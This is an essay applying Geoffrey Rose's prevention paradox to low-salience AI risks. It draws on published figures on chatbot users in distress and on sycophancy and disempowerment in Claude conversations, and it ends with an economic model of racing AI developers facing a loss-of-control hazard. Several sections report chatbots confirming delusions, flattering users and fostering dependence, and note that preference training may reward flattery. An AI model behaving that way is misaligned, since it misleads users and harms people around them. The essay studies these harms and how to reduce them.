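# The prevention paradox and underinvestment in low-salience AI risk reduction

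## What the prevention paradox is

The prevention paradox is a finding from epidemiology that a preventive measure can save many lives across a population but do very little for each person who takes part. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described it in 1981 in *Strategy of prevention*, an article on heart disease, and built a wider theory around it in 1985 in *Sick individuals and sick populations*. Rose wrote that a measure that "brings much benefit to the population offers little to each participating individual", and his examples included immunisation and seat belts. People therefore have little personal reason to take part, so prevention that would do a great deal of good in total may never happen.

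A similar paradox may help explain why AI developers (the companies that train AI models), the people who use their products, and governments spend too little on risks whose harm is spread thinly, delayed or hard to see. Rose wrote about disease, and nobody appears to have published work that applies the paradox by name to AI developers. Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf (2026) come closest in *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*. They use the paradox to examine AI applications that give people tailored advice about alcohol, tobacco and drugs, so they treat AI as a tool for prevention rather than the source of the risk. Applying the paradox to AI developers is an inference, and it requires the original argument in some detail because looser versions mix up several different reasons for neglecting prevention.

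### Causes of cases and causes of incidence

Rose often encouraged medical students to ask why this patient got this disease at this time, which is a question about the causes of individual cases. Asking why this population has so much of the disease is a different question, about the causes of incidence, the rate at which new cases appear.

The causes of differences between individuals in a population can be completely different from the causes of differences between populations. Rose compared the blood pressure of middle-aged men in two populations, Kenyan nomads and London civil servants. Within each group the men varied by about the same proportion, probably for much the same reasons, many of them genetic, but the whole London distribution was higher. A researcher could work out why one civil servant had higher blood pressure than another without learning anything about why high blood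 pressure was common in London and absent among the nomads.

A cause is especially easy to miss when everyone is exposed to it. Rose pointed out that if every person smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers who compared the sick with the healthy would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. They would have to compare populations, or follow one population as its habits changed, to find the real cause.

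The question researchers ask also affects the remedy they find. Marmot (2001), in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, gives the example of children falling ill from dirty water. Studying why some children in a village fall ill and others do not might lead to advice about boiling water, while studying why one village has more illness than another might lead to a clean water supply.

Rose distinguished two strategies of prevention. The high-risk strategy identifies and protects the few people in greatest danger. The population strategy lowers everyone's risk a little by acting on whatever makes the disease common.

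Rose thought the high-risk strategy had strengths. It gives people advice that fits them, and they tend to act on it. In a trial among London civil servants, Rose's team screened some 20,000 men, identified about 1,500 smokers with signs of special risk, and counselled a random half to stop smoking. Rose attributed the excellent results to the men knowing that they had a particular reason to quit. Doctors also prefer to intervene when they can see a justification in the individual patient.

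The main weakness of the high-risk strategy is that doctors predict individual illness badly. In a British heart disease project that Rose cited, the highest-risk men were the 2% who had risk factors as well as early signs of heart disease. Only 22% of them had a heart attack over five years. The strategy also leaves the underlying causes in place, so each generation produces new people who need protection.

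And most cases may arise outside the high-risk group altogether. Rose illustrated this with figures on Down's syndrome, a condition whose likelihood rises steeply with the mother's age:

| Mother's age | Share of all births | Share of Down's syndrome births | Risk per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 78% | 51% | 0.7 |
| 30–34 | 16% | 20% | 1.3 |
| 35–39 | 5% | 16% | 3.7 |
| 40–44 | 0.95% | 11% | 13.1 |
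| 45 and over | 0.05% | 2% | 34.6 |

Mothers of 40 and over faced by far the highest risk, but they had about 1% of the births and 13% of the cases. Mothers under 30 faced the lowest risk but had half the cases because there were so many of them. Some writers call this pattern the prevention paradox. Strictly, Rose's paradox concerns who gains from a measure and by how much, not where cases come from. The pattern explains why the paradox is so common. When most cases come from people at low risk, preventing them means asking something of many people who would probably have been fine.

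The possible gains are still large. Using data from the Framingham Study, a long-running American study of heart disease, Rose estimated that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would cut deaths attributable to blood pressure by about 30%.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical population of a million people, 5% have a 2% chance of getting a disease each year, and the other 95% have a 0.2% chance. A health service can either halve the risk for the first group or cut the risk for everyone else by 30%.

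| | High-risk group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Yearly risk | 2% | 0.2% |
| Cases a year with no prevention | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Effect of the measure on risk | Halves it | Cuts it by 30% |
| Cases prevented a year | 500 | 570 |
| Participants who avoid the disease | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 1,670 |

The measure for everyone else prevents more cases, even though each participant benefits far less. It lowers a participant's yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.14%, a drop of 0.06 percentage points, compared with one percentage point for someone in the high-risk group. Each high-risk participant therefore benefits about 16.7 times as much, but the larger group has 19 times as many people. In general, the broad measure prevents more cases whenever the ratio of the group sizes exceeds the ratio of the individual benefits.

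The condition can easily fail. If the high-risk group's yearly risk were 3%, halving it would prevent 750 cases, and the high-risk strategy would be the better one. A 2020 study of smoking, *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, notes that, in general, the better strategy depends on the disease, how its risk factors are distributed, and how far a programme can realistically reduce them. High risk also does not guarantee a high benefit, because some people at high risk do not respond to treatment and may still suffer its side effects, as *The High-benefit Approach* (2025) points out. Rose did not treat the two strategies as rivals in most cases and expected many diseases to need both.

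The figure of 1 in 1,670 is an average. In any year the measure prevents the disease in 570 people and does nothing for the rest, but nobody can identify the 570, before or afterwards. Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* asks whether an individual's risk is an independent quantity, as blood pressure is. The paradox arises as long as people use the average to decide, and they have no better information.

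### Small benefits, external benefits and invisible success

Prevention can face three obstacles with different causes: a small benefit to each participant, a benefit that goes to somebody else, and success that nobody can see. People often treat these as one problem, but a remedy for one can leave the others in place.

In the worked example, nobody's precaution protects anyone else, so all 570 people who escape the disease are participants. The benefit to each participant can therefore be small even when a measure has no external benefit, meaning benefit to people other than the one who pays for it.

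Suppose each person would value escaping the disease at £50,000. Taking part is then worth £30 a year to each person (£50,000 × 0.0006). If it costs £20, including the inconvenience, each participant gains £10 and all 950,000 together gain £9.5 million. Many will still not take part, because a slightly lower chance of illness does not feel worth £30. Rose also saw this as a problem of motivation, because people mostly act for "substantial and immediate rewards".

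If taking part instead costs £40, each participant loses £10 and the group loses £9.5 million, because the group's gain is only the sum of its participants' gains. So when people face similar risks and costs, a small individual benefit cannot by itself make a measure good for the group but bad for each member. If people pass up a worthwhile measure of this kind, either they give small and distant chances too little weight, or each of them faces an expense or effort that would shrink if somebody acted for all of them at once. An example of the second is dirty water, which each household has to boil every day unless there is a shared clean supply.

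The calculation changes when a precaution has an external benefit because it also protects other people, as it might with an infectious disease. If each person's precaution still costs them £40 and gives them £30 of benefit, but also gives other people £30 of protection, it produces £60 of benefit for £40. Everyone would be better off if everyone took part, yet each person still loses £10 by taking part, whatever the others do. Better information will not help, because a self-interested person who understands the figures will still refuse. Rose's examples include both situations. A seat belt mainly protects its wearer, whereas a vaccine against a contagious disease also protects the people its recipient would have infected.

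When prevention works, the harm doesn't happen, so people may doubt that prevention was ever necessary. This problem of invisible success is also called the preparedness paradox, and during the COVID-19 pandemic people began to call it the "prevention paradox" too. Restrictions held infections down, and some people took the absence of a wave of deaths as proof that the restrictions had been pointless. Rose had written in 1985 that preventive medicine earns doctors few grateful patients because its "success is marked by a non-event", but gave this as a reason for doctors' low morale and used "prevention paradox" to mean something else. Disaster policy offers evidence on how much invisible success matters to voters.

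One way to separate the three obstacles is to imagine an insurer that must pay £50,000 for every case of the disease in the worked example. The broad measure, at £20 a head, would cost the insurer £19 million and save it £28.5 million in claims. The benefit is tiny for each participant but large and fairly predictable for the insurer, which also keeps the whole saving. Invisible success is the only obstacle that could remain, because the directors might look at years of low claims and decide that the programme was a waste of money.

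### When a small harm outweighs a small benefit

Rose listed four drawbacks of the population strategy. It offers each individual only a small benefit, and the public has little motivation to take part. Doctors also have little motivation to promote it. Many who took up anti-smoking education with enthusiasm lost heart when only 5% or 10% of their patients quit. The fourth drawback is the balance of benefit and risk, which Rose called "worrisome".

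Suppose that both measures in the worked example seriously harm 1 participant in 1,000 each year. In the high-risk group, 50 people would be harmed and 500 cases prevented, which many would accept. Among everyone else, 950 people would be harmed and 570 cases prevented. The side effect would make this second programme do more harm than good, but it is so rare that few doctors would notice it in their own patients.

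This happened with clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug that doctors in the 1960s thought had no serious side effects. *A co-operative trial in the primary prevention of ischaemic heart disease* (Oliver, Heady and colleagues, 1978) reported on 15,745 healthy men in Edinburgh, Budapest and Prague, followed for an average of 5.3 years. About 5,000 men with cholesterol in the upper third of the range took the drug, and a similar group took capsules of olive oil. Neither the men nor their doctors knew who was taking the drug.

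Clofibrate lowered cholesterol by about 9% and non-fatal heart attacks by 25%, but it did not reduce fatal heart attacks. In the treated group, 77 men died of causes other than accidents and diseases of the heart and blood vessels, against 47 in the comparison group. Thirty extra deaths over roughly a third of the trial's 83,534 man-years is about one per thousand men per year, the rate Rose later quoted. The investigators concluded that they could not recommend clofibrate for preventing heart disease across whole communities.

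Later counts changed the size of the effect. *W.H.O. cooperative trial on primary prevention of ischaemic heart disease using clofibrate* (1980) reported 25% more deaths in the treated group than in the comparison group after an average of 9.6 years. Oliver, Heady and colleagues (1984), in *WHO cooperative trial on primary prevention of ischaemic heart disease with clofibrate*, found that the excess over the whole period had shrunk to 11% by the end of 1982, with no excess among the most recent deaths. That pattern fits a harm that faded after the men stopped taking the drug. The trial was also a fairly favourable test of mass treatment, because it gave the drug only to men with raised cholesterol. Men with ordinary levels would probably have gained less and run a similar risk.

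Rose concluded that the burden of proof should depend on the type of measure. Removing an unusual exposure, such as tobacco smoke or polluted air, can be presumed fairly safe, but advocates of adding something new, such as a drug, must show that it is safe. *Combating Disease Mongering*, a 2006 essay in *PLoS Medicine*, argues that medicine took up Rose's case for mass prevention but forgot these warnings. By the same reasoning, an AI safeguard that reaches hundreds of millions of people needs evidence about its side effects as well as its benefits, since a filter that blocks a few dangerous answers may also block many useful ones.

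### Low-salience AI risk and its participants

Salience is how readily a risk comes to the attention of the people who decide what to do about it. A low-salience AI risk is one they easily overlook because its harm is spread thinly across many people, arrives long after its cause, or happens where nobody is looking. Such a risk may do more total harm than one that gets heavy news coverage, or it may do very little, and part of the difficulty is that nobody has measured the harm.

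Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, apply a distinction from air pollution research to AI. Personal exposure means using AI deliberately, for instance by asking a chatbot for health advice. Ambient exposure comes from systems that other people have put in place, such as algorithms that rank a person's news, judge an insurance claim or set the waiting time in an emergency department. It can affect people who have never used a chatbot, and Parikh and colleagues call it "largely invisible". One of their examples is medical software trained on past spending, which underestimated how ill Black patients were. An individual patient could not have noticed this. Parikh and colleagues add that no nationally representative survey yet links AI use to health outcomes.

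Parikh and colleagues do not cite Rose, but their problem resembles his example of a population in which everyone smokes. If an AI system affects nearly everybody, comparing people within one country may reveal little about its effects. Parikh and colleagues suggest comparing countries with different rules, or the periods before and after a company changes its product. Rose recommended the same kinds of comparison for studying causes of incidence.

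Existing records capture dramatic failures better than less visible ones. Tempest-Walters (2025) notes in *Toward AI epidemiology* that public databases of AI incidents draw on news reports and voluntary submissions, so they contain only events visible enough for somebody to report. Tempest-Walters proposes scoring routine exchanges between professionals and AI systems instead, to try to find warning signs before an incident. The proposal still needs testing at scale, and it covers only regulated work such as medicine and finance.

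Applying Rose's paradox to such risks requires deciding who the participants are. Rose had patients and the public in mind. For AI there are at least three candidates, and by the reasoning above, the paradox takes a different form for each.

Users most resemble Rose's participants. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in many thousands, a typical user gains almost nothing from a safer version and may find it slower or more annoying. That user has little reason to switch products, pay more or complain. People with ambient exposure often have no choice to make.

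A developer's position is more like the insurer's. It deals with all its users at once, so a rate of harm too small to matter to any one of them can still mean many people harmed, and the developer may be the only party with the data to count them. Unlike the insurer, it pays for the harm only if courts, customers or regulators make it. Otherwise, most of the benefit of its caution goes to other people, while the developer bears the expense and any loss of ground to less careful rivals. The main obstacle for developers is therefore likely to be external benefit. The small benefit to each user makes this worse, because users who barely notice an improvement in safety will not reward the company that made it.

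Governments act for whole populations, so in principle they can weigh the full 570 cases rather than the 1 in 1,670. They may still neglect the risk, because officials must justify a visible cost now by pointing to a harm that voters may never see. When an AI system operates worldwide, much of the benefit of making it safer also goes to people outside the country that pays, so the problem of external benefits recurs at the level of states.

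## Chatbots and mental distress: small rates across hundreds of millions of users

Mental distress among chatbot users is probably the AI risk most like the diseases Rose studied. A serious problem affects a small percentage of a very large population, and a developer can change conditions for all its users at once by changing its model. Two developers have also published numbers on this distress.

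### How many users are in distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the same share seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's audience at 800 million people a week. At that size, the first two rates correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Some people showed more than one kind of sign, so adding the groups would count them twice.

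These weekly figures are a poor guide to how many people are affected over a year. If the same 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly total would be 560,000. If they were different people each week, it would be about 29 million. The actual total must be somewhere in between, and where it falls matters for prevention, because a small group with lasting problems needs different help from a large group with brief ones.

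The rates also measure distress among users, not harm caused by ChatGPT. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are psychotic or suicidal for reasons unrelated to software, and some will tell a chatbot. ChatGPT may have made some of these people worse and persuaded others to call a doctor. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know what would have happened to the same people without ChatGPT. Families have sued developers over individual deaths, but even a clear verdict about one death would not show how common such cases are.

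The estimates are uncertain even as counts of distress. OpenAI warned that because the events are so rare, small differences in method can change the estimates a great deal. If its software wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, those errors would account for 400,000 of the 560,000. Raicu also quotes a warning from Steven Adler, who led safety work at OpenAI until late 2024, that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

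### What the chatbot contributes

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed both sides of 1.5 million conversations between users and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would leave a person with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that did not reflect that person's own values.

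Nobody read the conversations. A small Claude model first discarded those with no apparent relevance, such as routine coding, which left about 110,000. A larger one then rated each of the rest for three problems, on a scale from none to severe. Anthropic published the resulting rates:

| Problem | What a severe case looks like | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or invents facts | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
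| Value judgment distortion | The user relies on Claude to decide what is right and wrong | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Few conversations have severe potential for reality distortion, but Sharma and colleagues calculated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations.

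Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some of them ended relationships or confronted people they believed were conspiring against them. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice have no reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

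The ratings are fairly rough. When a person rated 50 of the conversations, the larger model gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Sharma and colleagues checked the search for real effects against only a handful of known examples. They also didn't compare users with people who took the same problem to a friend, a horoscope or a search engine. Neither company has measured how much illness its chatbot causes or prevents. OpenAI counted people in distress but didn't establish how ChatGPT affected them, and Sharma and colleagues didn't follow users after the risky exchanges they counted.

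### Where the cases come from

Rose showed that a large group at low risk can produce more cases than a small group at high risk. Anthropic's figures allow a rough test of whether this holds for chatbots, since they give each topic's rate of moderate or severe potential and its share of all conversations. Multiplying the two shows how much each topic contributes to the total of worrying conversations.

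| Topic | Share of conversations | Rate of moderate or severe potential | Worrying conversations per 10,000 of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 40% | Near 0% | Very few |
| Education and career | 38% | Under 1% | Under 38 |
| Business and finance | 26% | 1.2% | 31 |
| Science and technology | 17% | Under 1% | Under 17 |
| Creative arts | 14% | Under 1% | Under 14 |
| Legal and government | Under 8% | 3% | Under 24 |
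| Healthcare and wellness | Under 8% | 5.6% | Under 45 |
| Society and culture | Under 8% | 6.2% | Under 50 |
| Relationships and lifestyle | Under 8% | 9.5% | Under 76 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one conversation can cover several topics. The table omits two small topics with low rates.

The five large topics account for at most about 100 worrying conversations in every 10,000. The three topics with the highest rates would account for more if each made up over about 4.7% of conversations, which is possible because each has a share somewhere below 8%. Sharma and colleagues give slightly lower rates for these three topics, which would raise the threshold from 4.7% to about 5.6%. If the topics listed as "under 1%" have rates of about 0.5%, the large topics would account for only about 66, and the threshold would fall from 4.7% to 3.1%.

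The small, high-rate topics probably produce at least as many cases as the large ones, though we can't be certain from these figures. In Rose's table on Down's syndrome, the largest and safest group had half the cases. That pattern does not hold here, because software development is the largest topic and has almost no cases.

Anthropic's later figures on flattery allow a second test. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations, each from a different user, and found roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, meaning that it agreed too readily or praised too much. The figure was 25% in conversations about relationships.

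Relationships made up 12% of the requests for guidance, so they account for about 3 of the 9 sycophantic conversations in every 100, or one third. Spirituality had an even higher rate of sycophancy, 38%, but Anthropic found that relationships produced the most cases of any topic, so spirituality can have added at most another third. The other topics, with much lower rates, must therefore have produced between one third and two thirds of the cases. This is closer to Rose's pattern, and a developer that dealt only with the two topics with the highest rates would miss a large part of the problem.

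Both tests are limited because they group conversations by topic, whereas Rose's table grouped people. Someone who spends the day asking Claude about code may ask about a failing marriage in the evening. Sharma and colleagues found that worrying conversations were more common when the user seemed vulnerable, and about 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. But they could not follow a person from one conversation to the next. The risk clearly varies by topic, but how far it is concentrated in a few people remains unknown.

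### Why users may prefer the riskier answer

People in Rose's examples had little to gain from prevention, but chatbot users may actively dislike it. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. For all three problems, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher proportion of thumbs up than average.

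Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. That makes sense, since people who wrongly believe in a conspiracy against them do not know that anything has gone wrong. Developers therefore cannot rely on complaints to discover the problem.

People choose whether to rate a conversation, so these users may not be typical. We also can't tell from the ratings what the same users would have thought of a more cautious answer. Experiments can test that. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two, with about 1,600 participants in total. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a less flattering model. Those who talked to the flattering model became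 more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

The experiments measured what people intended to do shortly after a conversation, so they do not establish that flattery ends friendships. They do suggest that some of the harm falls on people other than the user. If a chatbot persuades a man that his sister is entirely to blame for their quarrel, she suffers too, even if she has never used it. A less flattering model would therefore have an external benefit, which the person choosing a chatbot has little reason to consider.

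This gives developers a reason not to reduce flattery, and it could also affect how they train their models. Developers often train a separate "preference model" to predict which of two answers people would choose, then reward the chatbot for answers that score well. If people prefer flattering answers, the chatbot may learn from this training to flatter.

Sharma and colleagues tested this on 360 invented conversations designed to get a chatbot to take over a user's judgment. They generated up to 32 answers to each and had one of Anthropic's preference models pick the best. The rate of disempowering answers changed little when the model had more answers to pick from, so it neither pushed Claude strongly towards such answers, as the thumbs-up ratings might have suggested, nor steered Claude away from them.

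One of their examples also shows how hard it is to say which answer is better. A tired user who has not eaten and has a report due asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". The preference model scored an answer with instructions to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes, higher than one with much the same advice followed by a question about what sounded more doable. Sharma and colleagues counted the first answer as disempowering, but many people would call it helpful.

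Developers do sometimes reduce flattery despite users' immediate preference for it. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which users pushed back against its answers, compared with 9% of the others, and that users pushed back most often about relationships. It trained newer models on invented conversations of this kind. In a test that used real conversations where earlier models had flattered the user, one of the newer models, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic on relationships about half as often as its predecessor. Many other things changed between the two models, so Anthropic could not say how much of the improvement came from this training. None of these studies measured how much business a developer would lose by reducing flattery further.

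### Finding vulnerable users or changing the default

Developers have tried both of Rose's strategies. The high-risk strategy for a chatbot is to detect users in danger and get help to them. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced an optional feature that lets an adult name one trusted person. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the company may notify that person if its software and trained reviewers find signs of a serious risk of self-harm. The feature builds on an earlier one that alerts parents when a teenager with a linked account seems to be in acute distress.

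Rose thought the main weakness of the high-risk strategy was that doctors predict individual illness badly, and the same problem arises with chatbot users. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the 1.2 million weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 1.08 million people and wrongly flag almost 8 million, so about seven in eight alerts would be false alarms. OpenAI also compares the problem to medical testing for rare diseases, and says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

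Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms if there are enough reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to search. Detection can also miss the people it is meant to protect. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of such failures.

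The population strategy is to change how the chatbot answers everybody. OpenAI did this in October 2025 when it updated ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 clinicians. The update reached users without requiring them to sign up or OpenAI to identify them. OpenAI estimated that, in real use, answers that fell short of its standards became 65% less common in conversations about suicide and self-harm and about 80% less common where users seemed emotionally reliant on ChatGPT. Clinicians who compared the new model with an older one, GPT-4o, on difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers.

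These are improvements in what ChatGPT writes, and OpenAI did not report whether fewer people came to harm. The clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

Transluce, a research organisation, found a similar pattern in independent tests. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of AI models released from May 2024 to July 2026. Newer models responded much better to people in obvious crisis, but were less reliable when the signs were unclear, for instance when a user asked for a story or a role-play about suicide. A detector would probably also be less reliable in these conversations, so neither strategy yet handles them well.

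The two strategies are also harder to separate in AI than in medicine. Treating only high-risk patients does not lower anyone else's blood pressure, but retraining a model on the riskiest conversations changes it for every user. Anthropic aimed its training at relationship advice, where flattery was common, and the new models became less flattering on other topics too.

### The same dispute in medicine

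Doctors have argued for decades about which strategy works better. In *A critique of Geoffrey Rose's "population strategy" for preventive medicine* (1995), Bruce Charlton attacked the scientific case for changing whole populations. He argued that a link between a risk factor and a disease does not prove that a small change in habits will benefit a healthy person, and that a programme involving everyone needs strong evidence that it will.

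*Revisiting Rose* (Manuel and colleagues, 2006) made a more practical objection. Rose had mostly considered a high-risk strategy that selected people by one measurement, such as cholesterol. Doctors could now combine several risk factors into a single estimate of a patient's risk, and they had statins, which lower cholesterol effectively. Manuel and colleagues modelled the choices for Canada and found that giving statins to people at high overall risk would prevent more deaths from heart disease than a modest fall in everyone's cholesterol. The difference would have been smaller with a larger fall across the population.

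Another objection, raised by Frohlich and Potvin in *The Inequality Paradox* (2008), is that population strategies can be unfair: they can widen gaps in health because people with more money and education are often better able to take advantage of them. McLaren, McIntyre and Kirkpatrick replied in *Rose's population strategy of prevention need not increase social inequalities in health* (2010) that this depends on the intervention. A campaign that urges people to eat better relies on each person's time, money and knowledge, whereas an intervention that changes the conditions people live in, such as adding fluoride to the water supply, reaches people regardless of these resources.

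Manuel and colleagues' case for the high-risk strategy depends on good predictions and an effective treatment, and chatbot developers seem to have neither so far. They are trying to detect rare events in huge numbers of conversations, and nobody has yet shown that alerting a friend prevents suicides as reliably as statins prevent heart attacks.

McLaren and colleagues' distinction also supports changing the default. An optional alert requires a user to plan ahead and have somebody to name. Sharma and colleagues found that in about a quarter of conversations where users depended moderately or severely on Claude, the user's other support was absent, estranged or rejected. Some of the people who most need the alert may therefore be the least able to use it, whereas a better default model reaches them anyway.

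Charlton's objection is harder to answer, because OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they can change what their models write but not that the changes improve anyone's health. A default that suits people in crisis might be worse for others. Anthropic found that some people ask Claude for advice because they cannot reach or afford a professional, and a model that answered every hard question by recommending one would not help them.

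On present evidence, the case is stronger for changing the default model and concentrating the training on personal topics, where the rates are highest. Alerts could be added for people in obvious danger. This conclusion could change if detectors improved, or if studies that followed people over time found that a small, identifiable group suffered most of the harm.

### Why slow effects are hard to find

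Almost no studies have measured people's exposure to AI over long periods and linked it to their health, and Parikh and colleagues argue that researchers need to start doing so. Most experiments so far have given participants one task with an AI system and measured the result soon afterwards. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying diet by observing a single meal in a laboratory, which can reveal how an effect works but not what happens to people who eat that way for years.

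Small effects are hard to detect even in long experiments. Suppose heavy use of chatbots raised a person's chance of becoming depressed in a given year from 5% to 5.5%. Among 100 million heavy users, that would mean 500,000 extra cases a year. A trial would need about 31,000 people in each of two groups, followed for the whole year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial with a few hundred participants would almost certainly fail to detect it.

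Parikh and colleagues outline a study of teenagers aged 13 to 17 who have never been diagnosed with depression. Researchers would record their chatbot use for 12 months, using questionnaires and phone data, and see who became depressed. They would also have to account for differences in earlier mental health, family income, friendships and social media use.

Cause and effect may run in either direction. Teenagers who are becoming depressed may turn to chatbots for support, which would make the chatbots look harmful even if they helped. The effect of time spent with a chatbot also depends on whether it replaces sleep, homework or seeing friends. And the chatbot may change during the study if its developer releases a new model.

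Sharma and colleagues had similar difficulty interpreting a trend. Among conversations that users had rated, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but users may also have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating their conversations. As the models got better at ordinary tasks, users may also have complained less about simple failures, which would make the worrying conversations a larger share of those rated. They could not determine which of these explanations was correct.

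Company records also leave out people who don't use the product. Parikh and colleagues liken this to studying the effects of smoking using only data from people who buy cigarettes. They cite a survey of 1,163 American adults in which 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, which leaves many non-users for comparison. But users and non-users differ in education. Of the adults who had not finished high school, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a university degree. Since education is also linked to health, simply comparing the two groups could make AI look healthier than it is.

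Developers hold most of the information that would help, including when each model changed and how people's conversations changed afterwards, but outside researchers generally cannot see those records. Parikh and colleagues point out that drug companies must monitor their products after they go on sale, and that government-mandated reporting gives researchers independent access to data on drugs and pollution. They propose similar rules for AI, including compulsory data sharing with privacy protections, independent audits and registries of people's exposure to AI.

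## Competing AI laboratories: what one developer gains from its own caution

A developer with complete records of the harm its models cause would still have to decide whether preventing that harm was worth the money. Most of the benefit may go to other people, and a cautious developer may lose customers to a less cautious one. Several economic models of this problem from 2026 differ on whether competition makes AI more dangerous.

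### When caution pays

Let *L* be the expected loss that a safety measure avoids, counting everyone who would have suffered it. Let *s* be the developer's share of that loss, *c* the cost of the measure, and *b* the business that the developer loses to rivals by adopting it. A developer interested only in profit adopts the measure when

*sL* > *c* + *b*

but society gains whenever

*L* > *c*.

The second condition leaves out lost business because one developer's lost sales are another's gain. This is a simplification, since if customers switch to a more dangerous rival, some of the avoided harm happens anyway, which makes *L* smaller.

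Suppose a hypothetical measure costs $50 million and avoids $1 billion in expected loss, a net gain to society of $950 million. A developer that bears 3% of the loss saves only $30 million, so it declines. One that bears 6% saves $60 million and accepts, unless caution also costs it $40 million in sales. Its total cost would then be $90 million, and it would need to bear more than 9% of the loss to come out ahead.

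People in Rose's examples may pass up a precaution that is worthwhile for them, but the developer that bears 3% of the loss has correctly calculated its own interest. For the worst harms, its share may be even smaller, because limited liability caps what shareholders can lose.

A developer may also support a rule requiring precautions it would not take alone. Suppose each of three identical developers could spend $50 million to avoid a separate $1 billion loss. Each bears 3% of every loss, whoever causes it, perhaps because any serious accident would bring restrictions on the whole industry. A developer acting alone spends $50 million to save itself $30 million. Under a common rule it still spends $50 million, but the three precautions together save it $90 million. It also has less reason to worry about lost sales, because its rivals face the same expense. A developer can therefore call for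 regulation and refuse to act first without contradicting itself.

### A race between three developers

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to work out how much of the problem comes from rivalry and how much from the developer's small share of the loss. Gan models three identical developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

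Each developer divides its compute (chips, and the data centres and electricity they need) among three uses. At full speed, 50% goes to research that makes models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. Developers choose the share for capability research, while the safety share stays at 5%. Total compute doubles every six months. Research has diminishing returns, so four times the compute only doubles the pace, and halving the share for capability research lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to just 22.

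The catastrophe in the model is a loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, or monthly rate of risk, is

hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, *k* is the danger of each step up to a stronger and less familiar model, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the 5% share multiplies all later danger by about 0.36. Slowing down therefore gives developers more knowledge by the time they reach each level of capability, but it also exposes the world to each level for longer. The first effect is larger in Gan's main case. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), which comes to 75% at full speed.

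Developers also compete for a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5, so a developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time instead of a third. Each developer's expected value is

chance of no catastrophe × discount for arriving later × (prize × chance of winning it + value it keeps anyway).

A developer that delays by a month loses 0.25% of this value because later money is worth less, and another 2.5% because its odds of winning fall. The delay also lowers the hazard. But a catastrophe ruins all three developers, and each counts only its own third of the damage, so each requires three times the reduction in hazard that it would if it counted all the damage. The table gives the reduction in *H* needed to justify a month's delay under four arrangements, and the resulting risk.

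| Arrangement | Cost of a month's delay | Share of the hazard counted | Reduction needed | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 2.75% | A third | 8.3% | 75% |
| Contest for the prize, but each developer counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | All | 2.75% | 33% |
| No contest, but each developer counts a third | 0.25% | A third | 0.75% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | All | 0.25% | 6% |

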